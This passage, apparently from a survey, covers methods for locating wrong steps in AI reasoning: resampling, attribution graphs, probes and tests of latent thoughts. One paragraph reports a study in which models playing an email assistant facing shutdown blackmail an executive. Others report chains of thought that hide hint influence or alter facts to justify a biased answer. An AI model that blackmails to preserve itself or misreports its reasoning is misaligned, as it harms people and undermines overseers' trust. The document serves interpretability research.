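*A* is the answer when the sentence stays, *A′* is the answer when the model replaces it, and ≉ means the two sentences differ in meaning. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the answers change but not whether they get better or worse, so an engineer debugging a failure would also want the success rates.

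In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Truncation missed this turning point because the model had not yet calculated anything and could not give the right answer immediately.

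The two tests also gave different results for which kinds of sentence matter most. When Bogdan and colleagues forced immediate answers, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model finish, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more. The answer may depend on a calculation that was already inevitable once the model had chosen its plan. An engineer who finds a wrong calculation should therefore also resample the plan that led to it.

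This evidence comes from 20 traces by one 14-billion-parameter model, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Resampling suits such problems because some of the model's alternative continuations succeed and others fail. On a problem that the model always gets wrong, every replacement sentence may still lead to a wrong answer. The method also takes a lot of compute. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence would mean generating about 14,400 partial solutions for a single trace.

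The test for a difference in meaning can fail on arithmetic. Bogdan and colleagues convert both sentences to vectors with a separate language model and keep the pair if the similarity is below the median for their data. "5 × 8 = 45" and "5 × 8 = 40" differ by one digit, so the filter could discard the replacement that matters most. Comparing the products directly would be safer for Carmen's problem.

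To see which later sentences relied on a bad one, Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed in every later sentence, which gave a map of influence between sentences. The results agreed only loosely with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* compares such influence maps for written and latent steps.

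### Why handwritten edits can mislead

When an engineer edits a step by hand, the new line may be one the model would never have written at that point. The model may ignore it or take it as a cue to recheck everything. Suppose an engineer inserts "CORRECTION: 5 × 8 = 40" into a longer solution, and the model rechecks every line and fixes a different mistake. The success rate would rise, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the multiplication step had caused the wrong answer.

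*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences inserted from other sources with sentences the model itself produced. In the main test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be shut down and has learned of an executive's affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan, some of which they wrote themselves and others they took from different models or contexts. For comparison, they sampled sentences from the same model at the same point and chose those with the intended meaning.

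The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on the blackmail rate, while some of the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100%. About 25% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11% of the resampled ones.

This result was reversed in mathematics, where only 9% of handwritten sentences had no visible effect, compared with 32% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context, so a handwritten correction to Carmen's product is probably a fair test, but a handwritten change of plan may not be. Where possible, the engineer can resample the line until the model writes 5 × 8 = 40 on its own, then continue from there. If a hundred tries all fail, the model may not be able to work out the product, but a handwritten correction can still show whether the later lines use it.

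Removing a sentence may also fail to remove its content. If the engineer deletes 5 × 8 = 45 and the model later writes that the sudokus took 45 minutes, the error remains. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again each time the removed idea returns, count how many rounds it takes to disappear, and measure its effect only in runs where it does not return. In the blackmail test, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. In the simpler resampling test, every kind of sentence had appeared roughly equally important.

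Redundancy can also hide a step's effect. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or deleting a single step made no meaningful difference in the vast majority of cases, and attributes this to the model recovering the answer from other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) accounts for redundancy by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small random changes to their numbers. If a step matters only when the earlier ones are corrupted, the intact trace contained the same information elsewhere. The paper calls a step decorative if it has little effect in either case.

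Reading the trace is a poor way to choose which steps to test. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes a geometry solution in which the model considers twice, in similar-looking sentences, whether it has made a mistake. One sentence raised the probability of the final answer by 0.42, while the other barely changed it. Steps with a large or lasting effect were fairly rare, so an engineer may need to search much of the trace to find one.

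### Planting an error at the start

Liao and colleagues tested how well models recover from an early mistake. They took correct solutions to competition problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and placed the rest at the start of a new reasoning trace. In a second version, they changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. The model then continued from the word "Alternatively", a cue to try another approach.

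| Model | Accuracy after the correct opening | Accuracy after the altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

These drops overstate the damage from an ordinary early mistake. The correct opening is nearly a full solution, so it raises the success rate considerably. The altered opening ends a complete and plausible argument with a wrong number, and that error may be harder to detect than a slip in the first line.

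Their benchmark, LaBoR, allows a fairer comparison. It has 53 competition questions, each with a flawed opening of about 1,355 tokens written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Liao and colleagues kept only openings from which neither that model nor a 14-billion-parameter one recovered. They then compared each tested model's accuracy after the flawed opening with its accuracy from the question alone. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or about two to six questions. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest, answered 47.2% correctly either way.

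The smaller losses show that models often recover from a bad opening, even one selected to be hard to escape. The differences between models are uncertain because there were so few questions. Most of the models were given an opening written by a different model, which may have been easier to reject than a mistake of their own. An engineer therefore can't assume that an early error caused a later failure, and has to test that on the model that failed.

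### Whether the text reflects the computation

Editing a written step can repair the answer only if the model uses that step. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and there is good evidence that some chains are unfaithful.

A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. Macar and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that chains of thought can leave out information that affects the answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints much more often than other models. The exact rates are hard to determine. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated method of classifying the outputs gave a faithfulness rate of 69.7% and another gave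 82.6%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint, and tests this by replacing the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues found that a hint usually biased many sentences slightly, so the hinted answer became gradually more likely as they copied more of the chain into a prompt without the hint. An error caused this way may have no single bad step.

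Unfaithful chains also occur without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river lies south of a salt flat and whether the salt flat lies south of the river. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Sometimes a model consistently gave the same answer to both questions and changed its facts or arguments to fit. After excluding ambiguous questions and requiring a clear bias across similar ones, they found this pattern in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking.

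The important cases for debugging a wrong answer are those in which the model changes a fact. If a model gives a false release date for a film because it is already biased towards answering "yes", it may simply give another reason for "yes" once the date is corrected. But the wording of the question could instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the false date would cause the wrong answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled which explanation is right. Correcting the date and resampling the answer would help to distinguish them.

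They also found invalid reasoning alongside correct answers to university competition problems. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed to have ruled out every *n* ≥ 2.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how early the answer is available inside the model. They trained a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its hidden vectors partway through the reasoning, and had another language model look for a stated answer in the text so far. On a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it. On harder graduate-level science questions, the probe and the text-reading model improved at nearly the same rate. GPT-OSS, the other large model in the study, showed a smaller difference between the two question sets.

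A model may later change an answer that a probe can read early. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 initially favored the output that Python 2 would give, and the probe became about 90% confident in it. The model then identified Python 3 as the version specified in the question, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed. Across the recall questions, backtracking and similar moments were about half as common in traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. Their timing was inconsistent, though, so a written "wait" does not reliably mark when the model switched answers internally.

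In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found that a probe could predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's hidden vectors towards the opposite decision, its behavior changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The model often wrote reasoning that justified the new decision instead of opposing it. Changing the vectors gives stronger evidence than a probe alone, but the experiment concerns a choice between two actions, which a model may be able to settle before reasoning more easily than it could a long calculation.

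Written steps seem to matter on questions that require several linked facts. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports that editing the text of a step changed the answer in 88.2% of 873 cases. Changing only the model's internal representation of the step, at one layer, had a somewhat smaller effect. In 111 cases only the text edit changed the answer, compared with 14 where only the internal change did. The text edit may overstate how much the model relied on the step, or the internal change may have missed information held elsewhere. With Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of the internal change fell as the questions needed more steps, while the effect of the text edit stayed much higher. With the stronger Qwen3-4B, neither effect fell with difficulty. Results from text edits therefore warrant more caution when the model is small and the problem is long.

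### What an engineer can still diagnose when a step is decorative

Suppose correcting 5 × 8 = 45 to 40 had almost no effect, and the model still answered 75 in 46 of 50 runs. The next line might help explain why. If it reads 30 + 40 = 75, the total probably did not come from the written product. If it reads "Wait, 5 × 8 is 45", the model undid the correction, and the product may still be the cause. The engineer should also check whether 45 appears earlier in the trace before concluding that the written step did not affect the answer.

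If it is, errors can still be detected to a limited extent. A false line is still a reason to distrust the solution, although the answer may be right. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

The reviewer can locate the error only in ProcessBench's sense, by identifying the first false line in the text. The answer did not go wrong at that line, and correcting it does not fix the answer. The text no longer explains the error, and finding out where 75 came from requires looking at the activations that produced it.

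## Tracing a wrong written step to activations inside the model

An engineer can edit Carmen's solution to show that the wrong total depends on the line 5 × 8 = 45. But to find out why the model wrote 45, the engineer has to examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute to produce each token.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, introduced Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). The method replaces part of the network with a more readable substitute, builds a graph of what influenced the output at one written step, summarizes the graph as a list of numbers, and trains a classifier to recognize the lists that come from wrong steps. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model, and avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

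### From a written step to a graph

In each layer of a transformer, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and transforms the vector at each position separately. The numbers inside an MLP are hard to interpret one by one, so CRV replaces every MLP with a transcoder, a much wider network that learns to give the same output for the same input. For an input vector *x*,

$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

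The encoder *W*ₑₙ꜀ turns the 4,096 numbers in *x* into 131,072 feature activations. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the 128 largest. The output is then a sum of at most 128 terms, one per active feature, plus a constant. Researchers can work out what a feature represents from the text that activates it. One feature might respond to multiplication. Training the transcoders took 10 billion tokens of text and 32 high-end GPUs.

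The second stage builds an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidates for the next output token. An edge from a source *s* to a target *t* has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the activation of the source and *w*ₛ→ₜ is the effect of one unit of it on the target. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, *w* combines the vector that *s* adds to the model's state, the way later layers pass that vector on, and the direction to which *t* responds. If a multiplication feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 towards some token, it adds 1.5 to that token's score.

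The trace runs backwards from the scores of up to ten likely next tokens. It finds the features that contributed most to those scores, then what contributed to those features, and so on until it reaches the input. CRV then prunes the graph to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence on the output.

Simple addition works only if the layers between two features behave linearly, so the usual method holds attention fixed at the pattern from that run, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes. Suppose Carmen's model had multiplied 8 by the 10 minutes for a crossword instead of the 5 for a sudoku. Because attention is fixed, the graph could show that the 10 influenced the result, but not why the model attended to it. The graph also describes a version of the model with transcoders in place, which only approximates the original.

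In the third stage, CRV reduces each graph to three groups of statistics. The first covers the number of active features and the model's certainty about the next token. The second covers how active and influential the features are, and which layers they are in. The third describes the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes connect and how short the path is from input to output. The final stage trains a gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict from these statistics whether the step is wrong.

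For training and testing, Zhao and colleagues needed labelled steps from the model whose activations they were recording, so they could not reuse PRM800K. They had Llama solve randomly generated arithmetic and Boolean (true-or-false) expressions, along with the GSM8K test problems. A larger model judged every step, and a program also checked the steps for the generated expressions. They discarded all steps after the first error.

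### Why a high score still produces many false alarms

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), given here as a percentage. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Steps | Share of steps that are wrong | CRV | Best baseline |
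|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| Boolean expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The best baseline in each row uses only the model's output scores. CRV clearly beats it on arithmetic, even as the expressions get longer, and beats it by a smaller margin on word problems.

AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, but the number of false alarms does. Zhao and colleagues also report the share of correct steps that CRV flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the wrong ones. That share is 37.09% on arithmetic, 79.17% on Boolean expressions and 79.61% on GSM8K. The following counts apply these rates to 10,000 steps from each dataset.

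| Dataset | Wrong steps caught | Correct steps flagged | Share of flagged steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 114 of 120 | 3,664 | 3.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 19 of 20 | 7,901 | 0.2% |
| GSM8K | 627 of 660 | 7,436 | 7.8% |

Even on arithmetic, a reviewer would check about 32 correct steps for each real error. On GSM8K, 6.6% of randomly picked steps would be wrong, so at this threshold CRV is barely more efficient than random selection.

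Stricter thresholds produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes this trade-off as the average share of flagged steps that are wrong, taken over all levels of recall. CRV scores 28.92% on arithmetic, 0.97% on Boolean expressions and 14.3% on GSM8K. Random flagging would score only as high as the error rate, which is well below these figures, but most of CRV's flags are still false. Switching to a random forest classifier raised the arithmetic score to 43.68% using the same graphs.

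Debugging is easier than monitoring because the engineer already knows that the answer is wrong and has only one solution to search. Suppose a failed solution has four correct steps and one wrong one. If steps within a solution compare the way steps from different solutions do, CRV would rate an average of 0.3 correct steps as more suspect than the wrong one on arithmetic, and 1.2 on GSM8K. It would therefore often find the error in an arithmetic solution, but on a word problem it could only suggest where to look first. This estimate is rough because the published scores pool steps from many solutions.

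The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of about 700 synthetic steps, the judge model agreed with the human consensus 84.1% of the time, and human annotators agreed with each other 87.3%. Most disagreements concerned steps after an earlier error, which the final datasets leave out. However, GSM8K had no program to check the judge's labels, and when only 6.6% of steps are wrong, a few mistaken labels can make up a large part of that group.

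### What the classifier has learned

Circuit shape was the least useful of the three groups of statistics, although the method's name suggests that wrong steps produce circuits with a recognizable shape. Leaving shape out lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 92.47 to 90.89, while leaving out the activity and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.31. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a cluster inside the wider spread of correct ones. Many correct steps therefore look like errors, which fits the false-alarm figures.

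A classifier trained on one kind of problem did poorly on others. The one trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, below the best baseline, and the one trained on Boolean expressions scored 44.37 there, worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets gave 90.51 on arithmetic and 70.62 on GSM8K, about the same as the specialized classifiers, but only 65.18 on Boolean expressions. An engineer would therefore need labelled errors from each kind of problem and could not assume CRV had found a general sign of faulty reasoning.

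It is also unclear whether the graph shows how the error arose. CRV starts its trace at the last token of the step, where the transformer is predicting the next token. For "5 × 8 = 45", the trace therefore explains the model's prediction of what follows 45. Features that produced the 45 appear only if they also affect that prediction, so part of the signal may be a consequence of the mistake. When Zhao and colleagues traced from the end of the previous step, before the model had written the error, the AUROC fell to 85.95 on arithmetic but stayed at about 70 on GSM8K. The activations before a step therefore contain some information about whether it will be wrong, though on arithmetic the signal is stronger afterwards.

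### Correcting a step by changing one feature

The classifier gives only a score. To find the underlying mechanism, the researchers identified which statistics had influenced the classifier most, then searched the graph for the features behind them.

In their main example, the model had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 before adding the remaining 7, and got 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The graph contained a highly active last-layer feature that the researchers associated with multiplication. They returned to the point just before the error, set that feature to zero and let the model continue. It then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

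The second example went in the opposite direction. For (−(5 + (4 × 9))), the model reached 41 and then calculated −1 − 41 = −42. After the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

Zhao and colleagues present only these two successes, report no success rate over a larger set, and describe the work as a proof of concept. Both cases show that the model's choice of operation depends on these features, but they are weaker evidence that an abnormal activation caused the original mistake. In the first example, only one multiplication and one addition remained, so suppressing multiplication left addition as the obvious alternative. A stronger test would apply the same change to many wrong steps and many correct ones, and compare the results with those from changing other active features. If suppressing multiplication also disrupted correct steps, the change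 would steer the model without diagnosing the error.

### Simpler probes on hidden vectors

Training a probe takes far less work than building attribution graphs, so an engineer would normally try one first. In the CRV experiments, probes did little better than guessing. A linear probe scored 54.22 on arithmetic and 55.86 on GSM8K, and a small neural network did about as well.

That was a weak test of probing. Both probes used the average of the hidden vectors across a step, which blends the wrong digit with everything else in the line. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, they worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed and which therefore contain information only about which tokens appeared in the step. The type of classifier does not explain the gap, since a linear classifier on the graph statistics reached 89.5 on arithmetic. A probe that uses more of the hidden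 vectors might still close the gap.

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small transformer with fewer than 10 million parameters, to estimate how credible each step is from a frozen model's internal states. They conclude that these states are a reliable enough signal for choosing between candidate steps during generation.

A probe's score can be misleading if the text alone is enough to predict the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a GSM8K solution will end correctly, using the text before its final answer. Length and output confidence gave an AUROC of 73.1, hidden states alone gave 74.5, and both together gave 79.7. Hidden states therefore added 6.6 points to what length and confidence already predicted, much less than their score alone suggests.

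The most careful test of whether probes can locate a failure is by Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They studied long traces from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. Instead of the first false line, they looked for the step at which the trace became unrecoverable. They estimated this by sampling continuations from many points in each trace, as Math-Shepherd does, with *V*ₜ as the share that succeed after step *t*. The failing step is the first *t* at which

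$$\max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'} \le 0.1$$

The maximum covers all later points too, so a temporary drop does not count if the model later recovers.

The probe for the final answer had an AUROC of 81 at both model sizes. A classifier that used only text features, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 78 for the smaller model and 77 for the larger one. The probe was less useful for wrong answers in which a single step had made the trace unrecoverable, where locating a step matters most. At a 50% confidence threshold, it missed 81% of these failures in the larger model, compared with 47% of those in which the trace had remained recoverable to the end.

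Unrecoverable steps usually came late, with medians 70% and 75% of the way through the trace, so Subhnil and colleagues made a simple rule that predicts the position from the trace's length alone. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find the failing step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so the hidden vectors probably contain some information about the location. The probe on the larger model also did worse than the rule. The researchers suspect that noisy labels are the main obstacle, since each label came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point.

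Sampling continuations is slower but found the failing step to within two steps in 80.4% of cases, after checking an average of 6.6 points per trace. That figure overstates the search's accuracy, because the search used the same samples that had defined the right answer.

The first wrong step may be easier to find. Subhnil and colleagues cite work by Alvarez and Baheri (2026) that identifies it from the geometry of hidden states. They also cite Yuan and colleagues (2026), who shifted activations in the direction their probe associated with correct answers but did not consistently improve accuracy. A probe can therefore detect an error without providing a way to fix it.

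A model that writes a wrong line may still have the right information. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched the hidden vector at one token of a written solution into a run in which the model had to answer the same problem immediately. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that such vectors can produce the correct answer even when the written solution ended in a wrong one. If a vector from Carmen's failed run led to 70, the engineer would have reason to investigate how the model turned its internal state into text, as well as how it multiplied.

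### Attribution graphs for longer reasoning

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, built attribution graphs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per problem. A full set of transcoders would introduce approximation errors throughout those long traces. They instead compared the model with the version that existed before its reasoning training, kept the older MLPs, and trained small transcoders to reproduce only the difference:

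$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x)$$

In one trace, the model correctly concluded after about 1,100 tokens that the answer was 70, yet its most likely next word was "Wait". In the graph, that word came mainly from features that promote hesitation words, with some influence from features that respond to formatting marks in the prompt. The 70 had no meaningful influence, and no feature in the graph seemed to check the result or register doubt.

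To test this, the team removed all 5,623 features of these two kinds. The word "wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens, and the average response shrank from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy did not change on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

This intervention is much broader than CRV's two examples, and it adds to the evidence that "Wait" is a poor guide to where an error is. It does not prove that the model never checks its work, because the graph leaves out any checking features in the older MLPs. It explains why the model hesitates but not why it gets a particular step wrong.

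Memory use is a major obstacle to applying CRV to longer traces. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran CRV on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and it ran out of memory on two of four datasets. Their own method cut peak memory by about half by tracing only a few tokens per sentence, selecting tokens where the model was uncertain and where a change altered what followed.

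One method uses attribution graphs to judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. One network summarizes the attribution graph for each sentence, another summarizes the hidden vectors of the sentence's text, and the score measures how far the two resulting sequences differ. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%. The networks were trained on human labels to make this difference large for unfaithful chains, so a high score does not directly measure a mismatch between text and computation. The score also applies to the whole chain, so it cannot be used to locate a faulty sentence.

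### What attribution needs from the text

CRV examines activations, but it relies on the written solution at three points.

| Requirement | Written chain of thought | Continuous-thought model | Passes within a recurrent-depth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries between steps | Lines or sentences that each make a claim | Separate vectors, but their number is fixed in advance | Separate passes, but all contribute to the same token |
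| A correctness label for each step | A person, judge model or program can read the line | No claim to judge | No claim to judge |
| Output tokens to trace back from | Tokens throughout every step | Only the tokens written after the latent thoughts | Only the token produced after the last pass |

The missing labels are the hardest to replace. A judge can read "5 × 8 = 45" and mark it wrong, but it cannot read a latent vector in Coconut. Researchers can get around this if they know which intermediate values to expect. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gave CODI calculations with known intermediate results and trained probes to predict those results from its latent thoughts. This gives each vector a possible target, but a vector that lacks its target value is not necessarily wrong, because the model may hold the value elsewhere or solve the problem another way. Labelling such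 vectors as errors would train the classifier to detect departures from the expected method.

An engineer can trace backwards from the end of any line in Carmen's written solution, but Coconut's latent thoughts produce no output tokens, so the trace has to start from the final answer and run back through all six thoughts. The logit lens can assign token scores to an earlier vector, but the model never uses those scores to choose a token, so a trace from them might explain a number that played no part in the answer. The transcoders would also have to reproduce the MLPs' behavior on latent thoughts, and CRV's were trained only on ordinary text.

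A recurrent-depth model that writes a chain of thought still provides all three for its written steps, so an engineer could apply CRV to each line, although the graph would be much deeper. This would help locate the faulty line, but the engineer would have no labels to train a classifier to identify the pass in which the error arose. For purely latent steps, the engineer can start from the final answer and use patching or gradients, which do not require a label for every step.

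## Checking whether a continuous-thought model uses its latent steps

Even if the logit lens shows 45 at vector 4 on Carmen's problem, that vector may not affect Coconut's answer of 75. The model can attend to the question while it generates the answer, and if it computed 75 from the question alone, correcting the vector would not fix the answer.

It makes sense to check whether the model uses its latent steps before trying to decode the vectors. The engineer can end the latent phase early, remove all the thoughts, or replace them with vectors that contain no information about the problem. The engineer can also compare latent reasoning with direct answering after training on the same data.

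### Stopping the latent phase early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends the latent phase after zero to five thoughts instead of the usual six. They recorded the earliest point from which every answer matched the one after all six, which they call the stable match. If Carmen's model answered 40, 75, 30, 75, 75, 75 and 75 after zero to six thoughts, the stable match would come at three rather than one, because the answer changed to 30 after two. This test needs no answer key, so an engineer can run it on a problem the model got wrong.

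They also cut written chains of thought after each complete step. The table gives the average stable match as a share of all steps, written or latent.

| Problems | Base model | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | GPT-2 | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k-Aug | Llama 1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA | Llama 1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
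| PrOntoQA | GPT-2 | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA | Llama 1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the two logic sets, the latent reasoners almost never needed any of their thoughts, while the models that wrote their steps needed 47% to 98% of them. On arithmetic, Coconut on GPT-2 reached its final answer after about four of its six thoughts, and Coconut on Llama after one or two. Results varied widely between problems, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for both latent methods, so an engineer can't infer from the averages whether a particular failed run needed its thoughts.

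The logic results also explain why Dilgren and Wiegreffe doubt that Coconut searches several paths at once. In the puzzle that Hao and colleagues examined, the model wrote more steps after its latent thoughts, as it was trained to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think it could have given the same final answer immediately. They also found that the top candidate after the first thought on ProsQA is generally the model's final answer, so the model seems to have already decided by then.

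Models trained from scratch may be different. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), who found that such models search in parallel on ProsQA, whereas models that start from an ordinary language model do not.

### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues trained their own versions of these models and measured accuracy with and without the thoughts. They included two controls. The pause model is trained on the same curriculum as Coconut, but its thought positions contain learned tokens that are the same for every problem, so no vector is fed back. The mixed-stage model is Coconut trained with examples from other curriculum stages mixed in with probability 0.3.

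| Model | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama 1B | ProsQA, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% → 7.7% | 33.2% → 12.1% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% → 25.6% | 44.6% → 23.5% | 80.0% → 80.0% |
| Pause model | 26.4% → 21.4% | 26.8% → 3.9% | 95.4% → 95.6% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 30.8% → 39.1% | 51.7% → 49.4% | 96.0% → 91.8% |

On ProsQA, removing the thoughts made no difference with Llama and little difference with GPT-2, except for the mixed-stage model. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI lost much of their accuracy, which agrees with the early-stopping results.

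On Llama, the pause model lost most of its accuracy when its thoughts were removed, although it had never passed a result from one thought to the next. It computes something at each pause position, and the answer can draw on all of those computations. So if removing the thoughts lowers accuracy, the model needs the extra positions, but it may not reason through them in sequence.

The mixed-stage model on GPT-2 did better without its thoughts. It may have learned to write out its steps when it has no latent phase, because the earliest stage of the curriculum contains full written solutions. Its 39.1% is close to the 41.9% that Aswal and colleagues measured for a model trained to write its reasoning. An engineer can check for this by reading the output. If the model has switched to written steps, the test compares latent reasoning with written reasoning and does not show what the thoughts contributed.

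### Replacing the thoughts with something else

Removing the latent thoughts takes away both their content and the positions that held them. To test the content separately, the engineer can keep the positions and fill them with vectors from another problem. In *CALR*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both tests on two earlier latent reasoners, Render-of-Thought and DLR. Render-of-Thought turns written solutions into images and trains its latent vectors to match the images' visual features. DLR chooses each latent step from a fixed set of codes.

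| Change to the latent steps | Render-of-Thought accuracy | DLR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Removed | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Another problem's latent steps | 0.42 | about 0.53 |
| The same constant for every problem | 0.43 | about 0.53 |

Render-of-Thought does just as well with another problem's latent vectors as with those for the problem it is solving, so the vectors can't be carrying the intermediate results that its answers depend on. Wei and colleagues also tried to decode the original vectors and recovered no chain of reasoning. The model seems to need vectors of a familiar kind in those positions, whatever problem they come from. An engineer who ran only the removal test would wrongly conclude that the model relies heavily on its latent reasoning.

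DLR is more likely to mislead an engineer because its codes do contain recoverable intermediate reasoning, even though its answers barely depend on them. When Wei and colleagues hid the question from the part of the model that writes the answer but left the codes in place, accuracy fell to 0.01. An engineer could decode a wrong product from those codes, correct it, and find that the answer stays the same.

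Wei and colleagues designed the training of their own model, CALR, to prevent both problems. Replacing its latents with those from another question cut its accuracy from 64.3% to 1.4%, even though the original question was still in its input.

The choice of replacement for the latent thoughts can change the conclusion. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter chess model that made legal moves 61% of the time after reinforcement learning. Replacing the thoughts with a single fixed vector or random noise of matched size made no detectable difference, and removing them lowered the rate slightly. Replacing them with zeros cut it to 9%. All-zero thoughts probably never occurred in training, so the collapse may reflect the unfamiliar input rather than lost information. Random vectors aren't a safe choice either, since they were harmless here but ruined Render-of-Thought's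 performance. Thoughts from another problem are a better test because they resemble the model's usual inputs and only their content is wrong.

A replacement test supports the view that Coconut and CODI use their thoughts on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each thought with the average vector for its position, taken over many problems. With GPT-2 as the base model, accuracy on GSM8k-Aug fell by 26.0 percentage points for Coconut and 31.5 for CODI. With Llama, it fell by 25.0 points for CODI but only 5.8 for Coconut. On the two logic datasets, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

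### Comparing with a model that answers directly
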